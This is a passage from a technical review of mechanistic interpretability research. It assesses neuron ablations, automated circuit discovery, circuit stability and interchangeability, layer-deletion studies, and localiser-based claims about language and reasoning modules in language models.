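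Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. Yavuz then chose the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new wordings, and the margin fell by 24% on ten new questions.

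When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. A typical neuron in the group had an activation with a magnitude of about 2.5, which differed by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from the neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried anything about Paris or Stockholm, even though they look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals by the usual standards. They may still have a function, such as handling questions with two options, but the experiment didn't test for one.

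### Small subsets that also work

Yavuz's other study was more like the Lion King example. It used 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question that a model answered correctly and with enough confidence, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model read a question about the first step alone. In the Lion King case, that question was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

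| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the intermediate answer after the patch | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons needed for "Scar" to become "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For some questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own.

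This doesn't show that the neurons duplicate one another. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.9, any six neurons are enough to bring it below zero, so the group contains two separate sets that each suffice. If the margin is 4.9, it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must share at least eight. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs. Yavuz's data are broadly consistent with this. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a higher one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs checking on new questions.

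These groups were more specific than the one for capitals. They had similar effects on rephrased versions of their own question, but on other questions they typically changed the margin by only 9–18%, compared with 152–189% on their own question. Part of the effect was still general disruption, since patching in values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by 85–92%, about half as much as the matching values did. However, the matching values also raised the logit of the intermediate answer, so they did more than damage the original answer.

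As Yavuz states, none of this refutes Cammarata's demonstration. Yavuz used much smaller models and groups of 12 neurons instead of 18, mainly patched neurons rather than removing them, and never tested the original 18. If anything, the study supports the demonstration, because it produced the same shift from "Scar" to "Simba" in three other models. Its results are also preliminary, since it used only one set of random neurons per question and made changes only at the last token of the prompt.

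### What a localisation claim needs

Joshi and colleagues describe the result of ablating a circuit as an effect of the chosen ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". A stronger claim requires controls that match the proposed component in everything except its supposed function. Damaging random neurons from the same layers tests whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. It doesn't test whether the chosen neurons carry information about a particular question, so Yavuz also used values from other questions of the same kind. For a direction found by training, a suitable control is to repeat the search in a layer with random weights.

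Researchers should use several kinds of ablation, because differences in their results are informative. If zeroing a group of components does damage but replacing their activations with values from similar inputs doesn't, the group probably supplies a constant. If patching a direction works but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction may depend on a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

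A claim about a function should also hold on inputs that weren't used to choose the component. The effect should carry over to new wordings, but whether it should carry over to other questions depends on the claim. Neurons that supposedly represent Simba shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower, whereas neurons for recalling capitals should affect the answers to most questions about capitals. Yavuz also recommends reporting the original margin and the sizes of all the subsets that work, since "these 18 neurons change the answer" could be true even if four of them would have been enough.

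## Whether circuits are unique and specific to their task

Yavuz could test every subset of a 12-neuron group, but a whole model has far too many parts to test this way. Researchers therefore use automated circuit discovery, in which a program estimates how much each part matters to a task and keeps the most important ones as the circuit. If the circuit reflects the network, a new sample of prompts or a different scoring method should produce much the same circuit, and a different task should produce a different one.

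### How discovery methods score components

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two scoring methods that estimate a component's effect from gradients, as Arora and colleagues did for neurons, instead of patching components one by one. The simplest such estimate, attribution patching, takes the change in a component's activation from a clean prompt to a corrupted one with a different answer, and multiplies it by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability.

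Suppose a component with activation a contributes min(a, 1) to the output, so raising a above 1 has no effect. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero.

A version called EAP-IG avoids this problem by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At the five points a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

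The other method is relevance patching (RelP), which Arora and colleagues used. RelP replaces each nonlinearity with a constant, which Li and Subramani took from the corrupted prompt. In the example, this constant is 1, so RelP overestimates the size of the effect threefold. The two methods can therefore rank the same components differently.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani formed a circuit from the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's overall circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

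### Large components and single neurons

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, questions about the colours of objects, easy and hard science exam questions, and indirect object identification, which is the task with Mary and John. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and separately from single neurons. They measured three things:

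- **Reuse:** the average share of a per-example circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Specificity gap:** the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.
- **Necessity:** the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating random components, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
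|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples, but ablating another task's circuit reduces performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

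Reuse is high partly because there are so few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and its EAP-IG circuits contain about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks. Ablating almost every MLP block will also damage any task, which explains the lack of specificity. Addition was an exception, as ablating the components that its circuit didn't share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

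Low reuse among neurons may reflect real differences between examples. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, they found 256 latents that mattered in at least half of the prompts for indirect object identification. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important latents made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit that includes only the shared latents would omit the ones that select the name.

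### When the method matters more than the task

Changing the scoring method altered circuits of heads and MLP blocks more than changing the task did. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one of the circuits). Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 50 components, two circuits would share about 19 in the first case and 36 in the second. This is strong evidence that a circuit at this level is partly an artefact of the method.

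RelP may be worse at scoring large components, since its circuits had a necessity of only 0.11. If so, the disagreement counts against RelP more than against EAP-IG. But the necessity scores are hard to interpret, because the random components used for comparison should include as many MLP blocks as the circuit does, and this is often impossible. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, so none remain for the random components.

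The neuron results are more encouraging because the task affected which circuit was found more than the method did. The two methods found neuron circuits that were about equally necessary. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, but circuits for different tasks had almost none, except for the two sets of science questions.

### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections

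Two methods could disagree because one of them is wrong. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for several circuits that all pass the usual tests. The "Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis" is their name for the assumption that a function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism in the network.

Their circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 consist of connections between components. The search gives each connection an adjustable number l, and the sigmoid function σ turns l into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the search is to keep the connection. Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

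loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The fidelity penalty is high if the circuit fails when all other connections carry zeros. The sparsity penalty is the average of σ(l) over all connections, and the completeness penalty is high if the rest of the network can do the task without the circuit. Once the search has found one circuit, Chen and colleagues add the overlap penalty, which is proportional to the sum of σ(l) over that circuit's connections. Reusing a connection now adds a larger penalty than choosing a new one, so the search favours circuits that share fewer connections with the first.

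This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both had 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Random starting values, as well as the penalty, can make circuits vary. In 20 runs that differed only in these values, just 20 of the 6,560 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that each support the task in normal operation, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, although the rest of the network still contained more than nine-tenths of the other circuit. So one circuit can do the task when the rest of the network is turned off, but it doesn't take over when the other is removed. Testing a circuit alone is similar to using a patch that opens an unused route, because both show what part of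 a network can do under an intervention.

There is also some evidence of a common core. Twenty shared connections is far more than expected by chance, since 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common. With the overlap penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, achieved 86.7%.

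Chen and colleagues deny that these three are essential, because removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy until they separated the prompts by the order of the names. That makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can just copy the first name without working out which name is repeated. The experiments show that most of a circuit's connections are replaceable, but they don't rule out a small essential core.

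The circuits also vary partly because the test is undemanding. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when circuits only had to predict the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the variety that remains. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten connections from 40. If each connection adds between −1 and 1 to the difference between the two names' logits, every total lies between −10 and 10, so many choices must give almost the same total. Their proof assumes that contributions add roughly linearly and that the right answer scores higher by some margin. It counts the subsets of connections that could give the right answer, not the mechanisms the network uses when all its connections are active.

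### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

Circuits with different connections might still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three samples of prompts for each. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

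The study used ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. Circuits differed within bands as well as between them. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another sample from their band as on the original sample, with a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02 between the two accuracies.

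The researchers then added the connections specific to one band to those that appeared in all five conditions. The additions helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, swapping internal activations between bands also made the output follow the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as swaps within a band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such structural differences without functional ones "phantom specialization".

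A positive control showed that their tests can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised during training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

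The circuits for different bands were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits from rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits from common tokens scored 71.7% on rarer tokens. The circuits from rarer tokens were larger, which may be why they transferred better.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. To find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst might defend: the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

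The circuits also got different prompts right. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits' outputs matched in correctness on 60% of prompts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is too strong for the more accurate circuits. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, so those circuits were close to guessing, and independent guesses often differ. Among the largest circuits, accuracy reached 95% and agreement reached 92%. That agreement is within the 78–93% range that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in their four larger models. Kappa can be near zero even when agreement is this high. If two circuits each fail on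 five prompts out of 100, but never on the same ones, they agree on 90 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Such circuits are interchangeable for most purposes, but not for explaining the model's mistakes.

The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept one discovery method, with thresholds that gave accurate circuits. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that could hardly do the task. Circuits found by one good method may well be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not. Bayat Makou and colleagues' own comparison of methods suggests this. In the models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits retained 79–99% of the model's accuracy, but EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained only 2–15%.

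Mahale also turned each circuit into a simple statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs. About 48% of circuits implied early layers and 44% late ones. Even with circuits of the same size, two analysts would name different parts of the model 27% of the time. With random circuits, they would disagree 38% of the time, so circuit discovery finds something real, but hardly enough to support a claim about location.

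### Measuring and limiting instability

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose that researchers report how much a circuit varies, as they would for any other statistical estimate. When they calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

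They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80. In one model, two sets of EAP-IG settings gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, although each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

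Instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of it may come from using too few prompts. More prompts would reduce that part, but they wouldn't distinguish between explanations that fit every prompt equally well, such as those Méloux and colleagues counted in toy networks.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts. They run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts, deleting each prompt with probability p. If more than a share τ of the runs include a component, it goes into the circuit, and if more than τ exclude it, it stays out. They leave the rest undecided and omit them from the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about the other components remain the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

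r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Deleting 90% of the prompts raises r to 5 but leaves less data for the discovery method. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG circuits.

The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the method, so EAP-IG and RelP could produce different certified circuits. Voting can also remove something the network needs. If two components can replace each other and each appears in half of the runs, both remain undecided and the circuit contains neither. Anani and colleagues report high accuracy, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in their tests.

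### Stable algorithms with changing components

Hu and colleagues cited evidence that a circuit's algorithm can persist while its components change, so perhaps researchers should expect a stable algorithm rather than a stable set of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an example from 2024, in which Tigges and others tracked indirect object identification through training and across Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

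Language models are known to copy in two steps. Some attention heads record which token came before each position, and others, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. On the copying task, all 25 heads that showed the induction pattern in the largest Pythia model belonged to the core shared by all five conditions, even though circuits from different bands had little more than a third of their connections in common. Both the algorithm and its key heads were therefore stable, and most of the variation was in the connections around those heads.

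This reply keeps the claim that a network has a mechanism for a task, but not the claim that one particular set of connections is that mechanism. It also requires a description of the algorithm that is specific enough for a test to show it false. "Find the earlier match and copy what followed" nearly restates the task, so almost any successful circuit would fit it. The two-step account is more specific because it predicts that changing the record of previous tokens will make the model copy from a different place.

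A model may not even use the same algorithm for every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe work by Franco and others, who traced circuits for indirect object identification one prompt at a time. The circuits fell into families by sentence template, and the same name-copying head could receive quite different signals in different templates while keeping its role.

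## Whether layers and larger regions are functional units

Programmers write a transformer as a stack of numbered layers, and researchers often assign jobs to particular layers or to the early, middle and late parts of the stack. Each layer is a step in the code, but it is a stage of processing only if it does something the layers around it don't. The same test applies to larger regions, including sets of units scattered through a model, such as the "language network" that some researchers look for with methods from brain imaging.

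### Why the residual stream weakens layer boundaries

Suppose the stream x reaches two neighbouring layers, A and B, each of which adds its output to the stream. The results are:

- normal order: x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))
- A deleted: x + B(x)
- A and B swapped: x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))

In a network with skip connections, deleting layer A removes only what A adds, and the next layer, B, still receives everything that earlier layers added. If neither layer uses what the other adds, swapping them changes nothing. Without skip connections, the two layers compute B(A(x)), so deleting A gives B a kind of input it never received in training.

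Training can therefore spread a job over several layers or move it to another layer, as long as the information it needs is already in the stream. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in other layers.

### Deleting and swapping layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 study in which Veit and others deleted layers from residual networks, which are image networks with skip connections. These networks still performed well, even if they had not been trained with random layer deletion, whereas convolutional networks without skip connections did not. The 2023 paper repeated the experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

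Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which suggests that neighbouring layers do much of their computation independently of each other.

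Deeper models tolerate the deletion of a layer better partly because their layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, or about 31 million per layer, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia has about 58 million in each of its 24 layers. Deleting one layer therefore removes about half as many parameters from GPT-2 XL as from Pythia. Lad and colleagues also suspect that training with dropout made GPT-2 more redundant.

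These results are good evidence that a single middle layer is rarely an indispensable stage, but middle layers may still have specific functions. If a layer mattered only for dates, and dates made up 1% of tokens, deleting it could leave 99% of predictions intact. Later layers may also compensate for a missing one, as in the self-repair experiments. Removing the first layer makes a model fail at everything, which also makes that layer's specific function hard to identify. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, and its removal gives the remaining layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

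### Four proposed stages

If single layers are too small to be stages, groups of them might not be. Lad and colleagues propose four:

- **Detokenization:** early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers build up properties of the text that may be useful later.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, many components together turn these properties into candidates for the next token.
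- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove what is no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

The evidence consists mainly of averages that change with depth. Attention heads in early layers concentrated more on the previous five tokens than heads in later layers did. The logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, showed little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the model. Neurons whose output vectors strongly promote particular tokens then became common, peaking about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumbered them.

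The logit lens can detect a prediction only if it is in the format that the final matrix reads. If the lens shows no progress in the early layers, the model may still have a tentative answer in another form. The researchers also say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may be processed differently. By that description, the stages are a useful summary of typical processing but not parts with definite boundaries.

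Studies of newer models give the idea mixed support. If early layers process every input in the same general way, circuits for different tasks should share components mainly there. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found that the shared connections ran mostly between MLP layers and spanned the whole depth of the model. However, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and found that neurons for language tasks were present in early layers, while those for reasoning were mostly in the middle and late layers. This fits a rough progression from parsing a problem to solving it, though neither study tested the four stages directly.

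### A localiser for language

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a functional localiser, which compares brain activity when people read sentences and when they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 stream dimensions has 131,072 of these "units", which are not neurons in the strict sense.

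For each unit, they calculated a t-statistic:

t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation magnitude on sentences and non-words. The units with the highest values, usually the top 1%, form the proposed language network. The team then set these units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

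In ten models, removing the selected 0.125% of units caused a large drop in scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. After losing 1% of their units, the models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". The selected units also responded more to natural language than to arithmetic or code, and small sets of them predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units did.

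The comparison with random units shows that the choice of units matters, but not that the damage is specific to language. All three benchmarks test language, and a model that outputs gibberish would fail an arithmetic test too. The ablation is also drastic, because the residual stream is a running sum and setting one of its coordinates to zero after layer 20 deletes what all 20 layers have added to that coordinate.

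### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the damage may instead come from removing outlier units. These units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model. A method that selects units by differences in activation may pick these outliers because of their size, and removing them would then harm everything the model does.

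The t-statistic partly protects against this. A unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a t of about 4.4. Multiplying all its activations by 20 leaves t unchanged, so size alone doesn't get a unit selected. But if an outlier does respond differently to sentences, zeroing it changes the stream 20 times as much. A random 1% of units would probably miss most of the few outliers, so a fairer control would use random units with equally large activations.

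Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether a localiser picks the same outliers regardless of the contrast. They compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they localised a phenomenon twice, using different halves of the sentences, 63–95% of the selected units were the same. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

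This is good evidence that the grammatical contrast itself determines which units the method selects, but it doesn't show how specific the damage is when those units are zeroed. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on the relevant phenomenon by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models.

The selected units don't form a single region for grammar either. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. But different kinds of agreement shared many units. For example, phenomena involving determiner-noun agreement ("this hat", "these hats") shared 69% of their units with one another but only 10% with other phenomena. Phenomena that linguists group under quantifiers shared almost no units with one another. So agreement may be a real category for these models, while some other textbook categories are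 not.

### Localisers for reasoning and social understanding

The method works less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of ten models, and units specialised for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) in four.

Two members of that team later worked on a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which used 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind, the study contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. To find units for mathematics, it contrasted hard sums with easy ones. Removing the most responsive 1% of units did no more damage on the matching benchmarks than removing random units or the least responsive ones. On one mathematics benchmark,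 removing the least responsive units did the most damage. The selected units were also clearly not specific to their task, since removing the "mathematics" units lowered theory-of-mind performance more than removing the "theory of mind" units did.

The theory-of-mind contrast used only ten stories of each kind, so the localiser may have been too crude. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote a much larger set of 1,400 items and compared eight theory-of-mind localisers in 20 models. On average, removing the units a localiser selected reduced theory-of-mind performance slightly more than removing the least responsive units. Only three of the eight localisers individually had a larger effect than that control, one of them marginally.

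The localiser also affected which layers the units were in. Units found using stories about irony and deceit were mostly in the last layers, while those found using false-belief stories were in the middle and late layers. Removing the units chosen by the more successful localisers impaired object tracking about as much as social reasoning. These units may therefore track where people and objects are, which false-belief stories require but which isn't specific to reasoning about minds.

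### Circuits for formal and functional language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence (grammar and word forms) from functional competence (the reasoning and knowledge needed to use language). In people, formal competence depends on the language network. Hanna and colleagues used circuits instead of a contrast localiser to look for a similar division in language models.

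They chose five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and pluralizing invented words, and five functional ones, such as naming capitals and remembering which box holds an apple. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. If the models had a single region for formal language, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones.

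They did not. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. Every circuit included all the MLP layers, but the median overlap hardly changed when the researchers excluded the components and connections that all the circuits shared.

A second measure gave some support for a division between formal and functional tasks. The researchers tested each circuit on the other tasks and calculated how much of the model's performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01–0.05 when one was formal and the other functional. Grouping tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks together. The separation is real but slight, since a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task.

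### The case for cognitive modules

Han and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that language models develop separate modules like those of the human brain. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they scored every MLP neuron using attribution patching and took the top 0.1% as the task's neurons.

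Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with two million neurons, where each task has 2,000, two tasks from the same domain would share about 460 neurons, two from different domains about 120, and two random sets about two. The modules are loose because even tasks in the same domain have mostly different neurons, and tasks in different domains share far more than expected by chance.

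The researchers then gave one task's neurons misleading values while the model did another task. On average, this reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains. Formal reasoning raises the same-domain average because it had the largest effect and accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the same-domain loss is about 19 points, which is still much larger than the loss across domains.

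A rough version of Barez and colleagues' specificity score can be calculated from these results, with the other three domains as controls. This version divides the loss within a domain by the sum of the losses in all four, so neurons with no preference for a domain would score 0.25.

| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Average loss in other domains | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
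| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 0.56 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.57 |

Language and formal reasoning clearly pass the test, and physical reasoning passes less clearly. The claim of a separate social module is the weakest of the four, because the difference between the two losses for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

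Neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers. If these modules are real, each one spans several layers, and no layer is exclusive to one module.

### Controls, and a change of localiser

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and format, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning, so the texts and the method don't create the reasoning modules by themselves. But GPT-2 is a weak control, because it usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair, which leaves little for attribution patching to measure.

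The researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78 and grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for that measure, though less strongly than when they controlled for cruder measures of meaning. A harder test would combine the wording of one domain with the reasoning of another, such as asking how many characters in a story are angry.

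The modules also become less distinct when they include more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In one model, replacing activations with their averages produced the same pattern but much less damage. For physical reasoning, the loss was 1.8 points within the domain and 0.6 elsewhere.

Han and colleagues varied the threshold and the kind of ablation but always chose neurons by attribution patching. Other localisers give less clear results. Contrast localisers failed to separate mathematics from theory of mind, and Hanna and colleagues found little more overlap among formal language circuits than between formal and functional ones. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of units. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, but these were coordinates of each component's output.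 Arora and colleagues found such coordinates to be a poor substitute for the hidden neurons that Han and colleagues used. Another possible reason is that contrast localisers select units that respond to a difference between texts, whether or not those units affect the answer.

Both circuit studies, which used different models and units, provide some support for a separation between language and reasoning. The finer division of reasoning into formal, physical and social modules depends on one method. Ranking the same neurons in the same six models with RelP, or with a contrast localiser, would show whether another method finds the same division.
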